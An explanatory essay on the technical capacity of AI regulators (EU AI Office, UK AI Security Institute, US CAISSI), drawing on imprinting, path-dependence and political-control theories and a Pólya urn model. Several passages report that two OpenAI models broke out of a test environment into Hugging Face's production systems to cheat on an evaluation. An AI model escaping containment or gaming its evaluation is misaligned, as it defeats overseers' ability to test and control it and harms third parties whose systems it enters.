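# Technical capacity of regulators when AI rules are first framed

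## What technical capacity means and who holds it in AI regulation

Technical capacity is a public body's ability to understand, test and judge the technology it oversees. It comes from staff, money, tools and access to the systems being regulated. A government writing its first rules for a new technology often has little capacity, because most of the people who know the technology well work for the companies building it. Does that starting point set a country's approach for decades, or do law, politics and later crises matter more? The question matters now because several governments are writing their first rules for advanced artificial intelligence.

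Whether the European Union or the United Kingdom had more technical capacity depends on whether the term covers legal powers as well as expert staff. On 2 August 2026 the European Union gained the power to demand documents from the developers of the most advanced AI models, to evaluate those models and to fine developers who break the rules. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, though the European Commission's own figure a few weeks earlier was "over 40". The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the country's AI minister in Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, but no law allowed the institute to make a developer hand over a model.

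### The parts of technical capacity

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI policy in seven countries and the EU, offers a reasonable starting list of what agencies need: staff who can procure and test an AI system, people who can monitor it afterwards, suitable infrastructure, and funding that continues after the launch of a strategy. The list covers all kinds of agencies, including those that only use AI. A regulator of frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time) has a harder job because it must judge systems that belong to others. For that job, it makes sense to divide technical capacity into six parts: people, access, testing tools and computing power, legal authority, contract management, and money.

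Staff are the easiest part of technical capacity to count, but the counts mislead. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on these models, employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, which Pisonero Hernández covers in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a third figure of 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined. All three figures can be right because they count different groups. The safety unit's headcount is the relevant one for testing whether a model can break into a computer network, but lawyers in other units also matter for a case that ends in a fine. The mix of skills matters too. Virkkunen said most of the safety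 unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which presumably helps less in assessing biological weapons risks.

Access covers both the models and what the company knows about them. Anyone can query a released product, but seeing a model before release or reading the developer's internal test results requires either the company's consent or a legal power. Until August 2026 the EU depended on consent. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Virkkunen was asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. By then Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, but it could have refused.

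Testers also need sets of tasks, software that lets a model act as an agent, and enough computing power to run the model many times. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a government with large public computing facilities can support independent testing directly, while one that relies on imported hardware and foreign cloud companies faces tighter limits. Testers need a secure place to run the tests, too. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the evaluation they were undergoing. A public laboratory testing similar models would have to contain them better than OpenAI did.

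Legal authority fits awkwardly on the list because it isn't really technical. The power to demand a model doesn't help an official understand it, but without such a power, or a cooperative company, the official has nothing to examine. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that legal force should be assessed separately from clarity, resources and implementation, and the European and British cases support this. If authority is included in a single capacity score, the EU will rate well for its powers or badly for its headcount, depending on the weights, and the score will hide the mismatch between the two.

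Contract management is the ability to choose an outside evaluator (a company, non-profit or university team that tests AI systems), specify the work, and judge its quality. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 advisers, though the panel is not equivalent to 60 extra staff. The supply of people qualified to assess frontier models is even thinner than the staffing of the office's own unit, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Funding can provide most of the other parts of technical capacity, though slowly, but it can't provide legal authority.

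Lacking one part of technical capacity can leave the other parts unused. Narayan argued for expert public institutions such as the AI Security Institute by citing the British factory laws of the early nineteenth century, which did little for children in the mills because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example only partly supports Narayan's argument, because those inspectors also had statutory power to enter mills without the owner's consent.

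### The four choices of first framing

First framing is the period in which a government first decides what the problem is, which systems its rules cover, what counts as evidence, and who must supply it. One EU rule shows all of these choices. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them for "systemic risks" and reduce the risks they find.

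The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of AI harms: incidents with biological, chemical or nuclear material, cyber-attacks, manipulation of people, violations of their fundamental rights, and AI that escapes human control. Each calls for a different kind of expert. Lawmakers can write a rule about biological risks without a biologist, but they will struggle to tell whether a developer's test for those risks is any good. By contrast, Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces an October 2025 answer in which Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the British government, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. On that view, the thing to regulate is what a bank or a hospital does with a model, so the regulators of banks and hospitals need the expertise.

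Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can calculate this from the number of chips and how long they ran, and an official can check the calculation without access to the model. A threshold based on what the model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, would track the danger more closely, but someone would first have to test every model that might qualify.

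As Christoph explains, Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office require technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself only if that information proves insufficient or the Scientific Panel issues an alert about systemic risk.

Developers mostly supply the technical capacity, by running the evaluations and writing them up for the regulator. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), contrasts this with American car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls itself, analyses the data and shares them with the public. To do this, the agency needs a laboratory, engineers and a supply of cars.

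The fit between a rule and the staff on hand is weak evidence that the staffing produced the rule. A rule built on developers' documents suits an office with few testers, and the EU may have written its rule this way because it had few testers. But EU product law has required technical files from manufacturers since the 1980s, and legal habit would explain the choice about as well.

### Three bodies and their legal status

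The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government, which founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it in February 2025, and Kyle (2025), then science secretary, said the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development and cyber-attacks. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, as the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* records. Many descriptions, including the one on AISI's own website, still place it in the old department. AISI cannot compel anyone, so what it calls its priority access to top models depends on companies agreeing to give it. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham was still asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's expertise for independent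 evaluations (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

The Biden administration announced the American counterpart in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still inside NIST, according to a NIST slide deck (2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI; "super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI. Its role has changed less than its name since 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and collaborative research. CAISSI cannot compel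 anyone either. Its task includes making voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, as the innovation-policy non-profit SSTI reported in 2025.

The EU AI Office opened in 2024. Because it is part of the European Commission and not a separate agency, the Commission imposes the fines, which can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026 the office has had the power to demand documents and access, including access to source code. Under Article 93 it can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Christoph also describes a softer route, modelled on EU competition law, in which a developer offers commitments in a structured dialogue and the Commission makes them binding. For most AI systems other than general-purpose models, national authorities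 are largely responsible for enforcement.

### Why a testing institute is not a regulator

If a government tester at AISI finds, a week before release, that a new model gives real help to someone attacking a power grid, the institute can tell the developer and brief ministers. It can do nothing more if the developer disagrees with the finding and releases the model anyway. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when government and company assessments differ. The report lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment.

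The same finding at the AI Office could start proceedings under Article 93, but the office's difficulty is in producing the finding. With too few testers, it would have to rely on the developer's own account of the model, which would omit any problem the developer had missed.

The Hugging Face break-in raised the same issue in Britain. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Two months later, the business committee's report listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of the ten gaps it identified.

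Keeping the testers separate from the enforcers has some merit. The business committee credits AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants the government to protect both. Companies may well show a research institute things they would keep from a regulator that could fine them. It is much less clear how open they would be about findings that would delay a profitable release, and the arrangement offers no remedy if they withhold them.

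### Three claims about starting capacity

People who argue that early capacity matters tend to run together three claims:

1. Capacity at the start affects the first rules.
2. The first rules last.
3. The starting capacity itself lasts.

Showing that technical capacity affects the first AI rules requires evidence about the people who drafted them, who are often not the people who later enforce them. The AI Office opened in the same year that the AI Act became law, so its thin staffing in 2026 can't have shaped the text. The relevant expertise, or lack of it, lay with the officials and legislators who negotiated the Act. The office's staff can still influence how developers and officials interpret the Act.

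Christoph argues that the office should ask early how developers are meeting the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that guides compliance with the Act, before gaps "harden into accepted practice". This is a forecast, and its main precedent is the Commission's enforcement of its law on online platforms, which only goes back to 2023. It also concerns enforcement habits more than legal text, which has already proved easier to change than the word "harden" suggests. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems inside regulated products, to August 2028, and it added new prohibitions. It did not move the start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

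The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the safety and compliance units during 2027, but it is unclear whether the mix of skills will also change.

The thesis that a regulator's founding capacity fixes its approach for decades depends on the first two claims but not the third. An agency could grow tenfold and still administer a document-based rule written by a handful of generalists, because companies and courts had by then adapted to it. An agency could also stay small for thirty years under rules written for purely political reasons, in which case its limited capacity would have lasted without shaping those rules.

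Rules can also last because the limited technical capacity behind them lasts. Each time the legislature reopens the law, the same thin staff advise it, and it passes much the same law. This case is harder to spot because it can look like rules persisting on their own, but the remedies differ. Hiring better experts before the next revision would help here, but would do little where companies and courts have already built on the old rule.

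## The view that founding staff set the course

Two theories support the idea that a regulator's first staff fix its approach for decades. Imprinting theory, which mostly concerns where an agency's habits come from, holds that an organisation takes on features of its surroundings in a short early period and keeps them after the surroundings change. Path dependence mostly concerns why those habits are hard to give up. It is a process in which early steps make further steps in the same direction more likely, so that turning back becomes harder over time.

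### Imprinting

In his 1965 essay *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that founders can only build the kinds of organisation that the social conditions of their day allow, and that the basic structure then tends to last. One of his examples is urban construction. European cities had specialised craft workers, subcontractors and craft unions before the industrial revolution, and the building trade kept them. Stinchcombe thought this was partly because the craft system suits the work and partly because tradition and vested interest protect it. A structure that lasts because it works is not a problem for a regulator, so its designers should worry only about the effects of tradition and vested interest.

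The organisation scholars Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more strictly in a 2013 review. They set three conditions: an organisation must be unusually open to influence for a brief period, pick up features from its environment during that period, and keep those features through large later changes in the environment. The third condition is the hardest to meet. An agency that still employs mostly lawyers after thirty years counts as imprinted only if its job has changed so much that lawyers are no longer the obvious people to do it.

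Some public bodies do seem to behave this way. In *This Could Be the Start of Something Big*, Kelman and Hong (2012) describe a 1977 study by Meyer and Brown, which found that local government finance bureaus founded after civil service reform were more likely, decades later, to hire on merit than those founded before it. Kimberly found something similar in 1975 among non-profit sheltered workshops. Those founded when production was the dominant approach still leaned towards production long after rehabilitation had replaced it. Kelman and Hong's own study covers the crime-reduction partnerships that a 1998 law required in every local area of England and Wales. They link crime results about ten years later to the first managers' choices about how to get police, probation officers and councils to cooperate.

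These are correlations, and a bureau founded in 1880 may differ from one founded in 1920 in many ways besides its age. None of the bodies is a regulator, and none of the studies measures technical knowledge. Kelman and Hong also point out that Stinchcombe's own examples have since moved a long way from their origins. He had asked whether European labour parties would have been so Marxist, or the YMCA so Christian, if they had started in his own time.

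### Path dependence

For regulators, the relevant sense of "path dependence" is the narrow one in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, where Pierson (2000) limits the term to processes in which each step raises the benefit of continuing relative to switching. Political scientists often use it more loosely, to mean only that history matters. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the term had grown to cover almost any process in which someone could claim to find increasing returns.

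Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who wrote about competing technologies, and follows the economic historian Douglass North in applying them to institutions. They carry over to a regulator fairly easily:

- **Set-up costs.** A filing system or a testing laboratory is expensive to build and much cheaper to keep using.
- **Learning.** Officials and companies both get better at whatever procedure they repeat.
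- **Coordination.** A reporting template becomes more useful once auditors, law firms and foreign regulators use it too.
- **Expectations.** Companies that expect a rule to last prepare for it, which helps it last.

Pierson argues that early choices are harder to reverse in politics than in markets. A regulator with outdated tests keeps its legal monopoly, whereas a software company with a bad product loses customers. It is also harder to learn whether a policy works, because a year without accidents may reflect good rules or luck. Politicians have little reason to rebuild an agency when the benefits would arrive after they leave office, and most legislatures make it easier to block a change than to pass one.

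The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that path dependence matters only when somebody could have known at the time that another path was better, and that investors would then usually have backed the better path for profit. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a well-designed institution or raise venture capital for it, so markets don't correct institutional choices in this way. That seems right, but Pierson grants that the point about foresight has force for policymakers, as opposed to historians. A government may know that its early choices will last and still not know which ones it will regret.

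Pierson's most concrete figures come from Theda Skocpol's work on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (or half that, for single-sex groups). Of 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. This is good evidence that large organisations survive, but much weaker evidence that they keep working the way their founders did.

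### From first hires to a settled system

Suppose a government opens an office to deal with AI models that can help people break into computer networks, and its first five staff are four lawyers and an engineer. According to the founding-staff view, the lawyers will tend to treat the problem as one of responsibility and ask who at the company signed off on the model, and on what documents. An office of engineers would be more likely to ask what the model can do when someone tries to misuse it. Naseer and Heine argue more generally in *Inertia and Public Bureaucracy* that the education, experience and skills of an organisation's first members can fix who holds power inside it, and that this shapes how later entrants behave.

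The lawyers then turn the definition into a template for a risk report, guidance on how to fill it in, and a procedure for late or incomplete reports. Engineers would have turned it into a set of test tasks and a standard for running them. From then on, people who have never met the founders have to work within the founders' way of thinking.

To comply, companies now hire staff who know the template, buy software that collects the right records, and pay outside law firms to check the result. Some companies may have opposed the reports at first, but a company with a department that produces them has a reason to defend them against an unfamiliar alternative.

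Meanwhile the office grows and, sensibly, advertises for people who can process its backlog of risk reports. Kelman and Hong note that skills built around an early way of working also create a group inside the organisation that lobbies to keep it. Officials' attachment to it is stronger because their knowledge of the office's own forms and precedents is of little use to another employer.

So a proposal to replace reports with direct testing threatens investments that both officials and companies have made. The officials would need new skills or new colleagues, and the companies would have to write off their compliance systems. Both can honestly say that the existing system works better than an untried one would in its first year.

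Much of this account would hold even if the founders' professions had no influence. Companies invest in complying with any rule they expect to last, whoever wrote it, and agencies recruit for whatever work they have. Those steps explain why a rule persists. Only the opening claim, that lawyers define a problem one way and engineers another, connects the rule to the capacity of the founding staff, and it has the least support. Naseer and Heine offer a theory, without data on real agencies. Lawyers can commission tests, and a legislature may have decided to require documents before the office hired anyone.

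### An urn of legal and technical posts

A simple probability model called a Pólya urn shows how much the founders and the early recruits each shape the office's staffing. The office's posts are balls in an urn. A post is drawn at random and put back with another of the same type, and the process repeats. Pierson uses a Pólya urn to illustrate increasing returns.

With one technical and four legal posts, the next recruit is technical with probability 1/5, which would bring the technical share to 2/6. Otherwise the share falls to 1/6. The expected share after one hire is therefore

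(1/5 × 2/6) + (4/5 × 1/6) = 1/5.

The same arithmetic holds at every later step, so the expected share stays at 20 percent however large the office grows. Individual offices vary a good deal around that average, and about one in sixteen would end up with a technical majority.

If the office starts with one post of each type, the expected technical share is a half, but the final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the average is nearly useless as a forecast. The first recruit moves the technical share to either a third or two thirds. If the office starts with ten of each, the first recruit moves it only to about 48 or 52 percent. The final share then stays near one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so roughly two in three such offices would finish between 39 and 61 percent technical.

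In general, if the office starts with N posts and a technical share p, the variance of the final share is p(1 − p)/(N + 1). The variance is smaller when the founding staff is larger, so the founders can fix the course only if there are a fair number of them. This is a slight problem for the founding-staff view, since new regulators tend to be small. In a very small office, the founders determine rather little of the final share, and chance in the next few hires determines most of the rest.

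The urn model also assumes that new hires reflect only the existing mix of staff, that nobody leaves, and that nobody outside the office decides what kind of people it should hire. Real governments break the last assumption whenever they fund a block of specialist posts. If an office with 20 posts, 4 of them technical, adds 20 technical posts at once, its technical share jumps from 20 to 60 percent. If the urn process then resumes, the share stays near 60 percent, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so the hiring round shapes the office's later staffing as the founding staff did before.

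Raising the technical share of staff takes more new posts if a regulator waits until it has grown. A regulator with 200 posts, 40 of them technical, would need 200 new technical posts to reach 60 percent. This is the urn model's best argument for acting early, though the correction remains possible at any size. The European Commission's hiring plans for 2027 would enlarge the AI Office's safety and compliance units by more than half, easily enough to shift the mix if the Commission chooses to use the posts that way.

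### Why a weak agency can stay weak

The political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty model the role of politicians, which the urn model leaves out. In their paper *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), a legislature decides how much to entrust to officials who may be bad at their jobs. *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, their companion chapter on the US Congress, sets out a version of the model with a president who can veto laws.

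Policy in the model is a point on a line, and each player wants it close to their own preferred point. The legislature passes a law that sets the lowest and highest outcomes it will allow. An official then aims at some point, but the outcome misses that point by a random error of up to Ω in either direction. A large Ω means a weak agency. For AI, the legislature might want an office to hold back models above a certain level of danger. An office with good tests will set the cutoff close to that level, while one with poor tests will stop some harmless models and let some dangerous ones through, wherever it sets the cutoff.

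An agency's weakness does two kinds of damage, the more obvious of which Huber and McCarty call the efficiency effect. Because losses in their model grow with the square of the distance from a player's preferred outcome, random errors reduce every player's payoff by Ω²/6 on average when the official's action decides the outcome. A new law is then worth passing only if the status quo is worse than what the agency's error-prone implementation is expected to produce. Even a legislature and a president who agree completely will leave some problems alone, because they don't trust the agency to improve on the status quo.

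Low competence also weakens an official's incentive to comply. Politicians see the result but not what the official was aiming at, and they punish results outside the limits when they catch them. A competent official who drifts towards a personal preference greatly raises the chance of a result outside them. An incompetent official's results depend largely on luck, so drifting adds little risk and trying hard to comply gives little protection.

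When the expected penalty is small relative to the errors, the furthest that any law can pull an official away from the policy he or she prefers is

(γ × δ) / (θ × Ω).

γ is the chance of getting caught, δ is the penalty, and θ reflects how often the official's action decides the outcome, since the president or the legislature sometimes gets its way by other means. If Ω doubles, this distance halves and the average loss from errors quadruples.

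Politicians therefore delegate less to a weak agency, passing fewer new laws for it to carry out. But the laws they pass have to give it more leeway, because tight instructions would tempt it to ignore them. On this account, an office that can't test models would get few tasks and vague instructions for doing them.

The 2004 article also describes a trap in which low capacity gives politicians little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or the courts and other institutions that policy depends on. The companion chapter's formulas suggest one reason. Heavier penalties or better monitoring affect a weak agency less than a strong one, because Ω divides their effect. And if the agency is so weak that no new law is worth passing, a small improvement in its staff may not change that, so politicians might have to fund a large improvement before seeing any benefit.

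The economists Sisak and Swank find a similar trap in a model of trust between officials and politicians. In one stable outcome, officials work hard on proposals because politicians adopt them, even when the politicians can't judge the details. In the other, officials put little effort into proposals and politicians reject them, and each side's behaviour justifies the other's.

How much of this happens in practice is much less certain. Huber and McCarty look at the American civil service after the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace patronage with appointment on merit. In the decade before the act, Congress made about 240 changes to the federal code in each two-year term. That rose to around 340 in the decade after, and eventually to more than 1,300 as merit rules spread, covering 80 percent of federal workers by 1920. Huber and McCarty warn against treating this as hard evidence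 of a causal link. The country was also industrialising, which gave Congress many other reasons to legislate.

Their model fits AI loosely in another way, because it assumes that politicians and officials know equally well which policies would produce which results. In AI, the companies usually know most, and the model leaves them out. The article is also about countries where the bureaucracy is generally weak, whereas a new AI office in London or Washington is a weak part of a fairly capable state. Politicians there can look at other agencies and see the value of good staff.

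### Building AI capacity before the risks are clear

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, is the fullest application of these ideas to AI. It proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock reason that AI could be as disruptive as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that its effects are deeply uncertain. They also expect that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight sooner or later. They argue that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in proportion.

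Winter and Bullock want agencies to start collecting information from developers now, partly to gain practice. An office that has handled confidential safety reports for several years should handle them better in an emergency. This is a beneficial case of the learning effect in Pierson's list. Winter and Bullock think an unprepared government would be worse for the companies too, because it would regulate late, harshly and badly.

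The argument has supporters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, presented it to readers of his newsletter as a third way between regulating and not regulating (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*). Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* quotes the essay in calling for policies that keep options open and for "wise, capable institutions". Both were responding to the same essay, so their support adds no separate evidence about lead times.

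Winter and Bullock assert the long lead times without measuring them. Their historical examples are about how badly institutions predict. Some epidemiologists played down COVID-19 in early 2020, and the International Energy Agency kept forecasting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year. The personal computer soon made a 1992 American law on home taping obsolete. These analogies support acting before certainty arrives if AI also grows faster than officials expect, but they don't show how long it takes to build a testing team. Britain's AI Security Institute built up its technical staff in about three years, which is consistent with a lead time of years but hardly suggests decades.

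Winter and Bullock offer some direct evidence from AI that early wording can cause trouble. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models rather than to the companies that make them, and they report that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. They also describe an early framing that did not last. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report safety test results to the Commerce Department, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Because almost nobody had built anything around the rule, dropping it caused almost no losses, as the narrow version of path dependence would predict.

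Proponents of this view would spend almost without limit. They think a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted is still worth the money if it has a 5 percent chance of making the transition to advanced AI go somewhat better. This argument would justify almost every measure, so it gives little help in choosing between them. It also treats wasted money as the worst possible outcome, which is hard to reconcile with imprinting, the idea that early staff shape how an agency sees its problem. If that idea is right, hiring a hundred cybersecurity specialists now could leave the agency slow to notice biological risks or fraud in ten years' time.

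Capacity-building and rule-making are therefore harder to separate than Winter and Bullock suggest. They rely on path dependence when they warn against early rules, but they mostly treat early hiring as a way of keeping options open. Their lead-time argument does not depend on imprinting, since slow recruitment is a reason to start early either way. But if imprinting occurs, it matters who the first hundred recruits are. Winter and Bullock's main safeguard against obsolete rules is to let an agency update the legal definitions itself, and those recruits and the people they hire would do the updating.

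## The view that law, politics and crises set the course

Politicians decide how many specialists a new regulator can hire, how much it can pay them and what powers they will have. People who think politics sets the course therefore consider the founding staff a poor explanation of what follows. A government that wants strict rules will tend to write them and hire capable staff, unlike one that wants weak rules. If a disaster later changes what voters want, both the staff and the rules can change too.

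### Agencies that their opponents helped design

The political scientist Terry Moe wrote in *The politics of bureaucratic structure* (1989) that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." In Moe's theory of structural choice, an agency's powers, procedures and leadership are the outcome of a fight between interest groups. A group that can't stop Congress from creating an agency will want one that does little, so it may push for authority split between several bodies, many chances to appeal, or a leader whom a friendly president can replace. It often gets some of this, because a bill's supporters need votes in both houses and usually the president's signature.

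Supporters can weaken the agency too. They know they may lose the next election, so they write detailed instructions and deadlines into the law to bind whoever runs the agency later. These instructions also stop the agency's own experts from using their judgement, and they do not always protect the agency. David Lewis's *Adverse consequences of the politics of agency design for presidential management* cites the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995.

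One of Moe's cases is the American workplace safety law of 1970. Unions wanted the Labor Department to run the whole programme, while business groups wanted to divide the power among several bodies. Congress gave standards and inspections to the Labor Department and appeals to a separate commission. It put the research institute in the health department, so the regulator's main scientific advisers worked for another department. This looks like a design that opponents would want, but the existing location of the expertise may also have shaped it, because the institute grew out of a bureau of occupational health specialists already in the health department.

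Moe's structural choice theory predicts that a regulator will have few experts, or scattered ones, wherever a coalition that wanted weak rules had a say in its design or budget. Some politicians neglect the agency because they want it to be weak, so showing them that better staff would improve the rules won't persuade them to strengthen it. In the trap Huber and McCarty describe, politicians neglect an agency because it is already weak, which can happen even if none of them wants weak rules.

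Moe's *The politics of structural choice* (1990) adds that when information is scarce, interest groups with a good reputation gain influence. In AI, developers usually have the most information.

The theory fits Britain less well. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued in 1994 that a parliamentary majority needs to compromise less with opponents over an agency's design, but that the next majority can undo that design just as easily. AISI has no founding statute that opponents could add restrictions to, but it also has little protection from later changes, as its move to the Cabinet Office showed.

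### Procedures that favour chosen interests

Legislators can supervise an agency by holding hearings and punishing it for decisions they dislike, but this takes effort and comes after the damage. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative procedures as instruments of political control*, proposed that much of administrative law exists to give politicians an easier method. Legislators can write into law who hears about a proposed rule, who may comment, who must prove what, and who can sue. If they choose these procedures well, which political scientists call stacking the deck, the groups they favour will get their way fairly often without further help.

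The burden of proof affects staffing most directly. American law makes a drug company prove that a new medicine works before selling it. But for chemicals already on the market, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made the Environmental Protection Agency show that a substance posed an unreasonable risk, which takes a lot of scientists. A legislature that gives an agency this burden and a small budget has chosen weak regulation. If the burden falls on companies, the agency still needs people who can recognise bad studies, but it needs fewer people to run studies itself, so a small staff is not a reliable sign of weak political will.

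Procedures can also explain the mix of staff. The previous section imagined an AI office whose first five staff are four lawyers and an engineer, and whose rules come to depend on documents. The lawyers may have chosen to rely on documents, but the office may have hired so many lawyers because the legislature gave companies broad rights to challenge it in court and it expected to be there often.

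The evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. Steven Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a reform of how Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. Officials were more responsive to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was supposed to benefit, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Balla cautions that Congress may still have influenced the officials in other ways.

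In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed a large body of research on how regulators' design affects their behaviour. They agree with Moe that a regulator's structure often comes out of a political process, and that many of the people involved may care little about how the policy will work. But they find that the staff's professional backgrounds, their movement between jobs and even how close together they sit can reinforce or reverse the designers' choices. If so, designing an agency doesn't give politicians full control over it.

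### Why staffing and rules go together

The causal problem is easiest to see as a diagram with three arrows:

- Political will → early staffing
- Political will → later rules
- Early staffing → later rules (the disputed arrow)

The first two arrows are enough to make good staffing and strict rules correlate. Suppose 100 governments are writing AI rules, and half of them want strict ones. Of these 50, 80 percent staff their regulator well and 80 percent pass a strict law. Among the other 50, only 20 percent do each. Suppose also that staffing has no effect on the law.

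Fifty governments then have well-staffed regulators, 40 from the keen group and 10 from the reluctant one. Of these, 34 (68 percent) pass strict laws: 80 percent of the 40 and 20 percent of the 10. Only 16 of the 50 governments with thinly staffed regulators (32 percent) do the same. A researcher who counted staff and laws would find that well-staffed governments were more than twice as likely to regulate strictly, even though hiring more people would have no effect on the laws. Knowing that the hiring came before the laws wouldn't correct the mistake, because political will came before both.

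The solution in this example is to compare only governments that are equally keen to regulate. Among the keen ones, 80 percent pass strict laws, however well staffed their regulators are. But nobody can observe political will directly, and researchers would normally judge it partly by the regulator's staffing budget.

The political view goes too far, though, if it concludes that staffing can't matter because politicians choose it. Worn brakes can cause a crash even when the owner chose to skip the service. Early staffing could likewise be a real cause of later rules without being the root cause, and its effect would show if the politics changed before the staff did. Suppose a hostile government keeps an AI office understaffed for eight years, and then a government that favors regulation takes over. If the new government can write and enforce strict rules within a year or two, the early neglect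 mattered little. If it spends its whole term recruiting, there is a good case for the founding-staff view.

Staffing changes unrelated to policy aims would provide the best evidence of whether staffing affects the rules. For example, a government might freeze all hiring a week after one safety regulator filled ten testing posts, while a similar regulator was still interviewing. If their rules differ ten years later, staffing is a plausible reason. A specialist's unexpected retirement, or a new private laboratory nearby that hires away the engineers, could provide a similar test.

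In real cases, technical capacity is usually hard to separate from politics. A regulator with many vacancies may be one that politicians had already neglected, and a government that freezes hiring often wants less regulation as well. AISI, its American counterpart and the EU AI Office also date only from 2023 or 2024, so no study of them can yet show an effect that lasts for decades.

### How a crisis can overturn a founding approach

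Before a disaster, opponents of a rule can often block it in committee without many voters noticing. Afterwards, legislators who block it may have to defend their votes in public. The money companies spent complying with the old rules also becomes a weaker argument for keeping them, because those rules have visibly failed. A legislature can also move the work to a new body, which immediately removes much of the old staff's influence.

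American financial regulation changed this way after the crash of 2008. Several bank regulators had shared the job of protecting borrowers, in addition to their older job of keeping banks solvent. In 2010 Congress moved most of their consumer protection powers to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The old agencies kept their experts, but those experts no longer decided most of the rules on consumer lending.

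Supporters of the founding-staff view can reply that a crisis only creates an opportunity, and that officials in a hurry use whatever expertise and drafts they already have. The political scientist John Kingdon described a similar pattern in the 1980s, in which advocates develop proposals in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to. The consumer bureau fits this pattern, because Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a similar agency in 2007. But Warren didn't work for any of the existing regulators, so a ready draft may well have mattered without any involvement from their founding staff.

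### What the events of 2026 changed in law

On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. By September, OpenAI faced a Republican-led Senate investigation, first reported by Solender and Curi (2026) in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*. Lawmakers worried about AI escaping human control separately demanded information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

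The incident made AI safety more urgent in Washington, but neither a proposed bill nor an investigation imposes a new legal duty on developers. The EU's powers over developers took effect soon afterwards, on a date lawmakers had set in 2024, so the incident didn't affect the timing.

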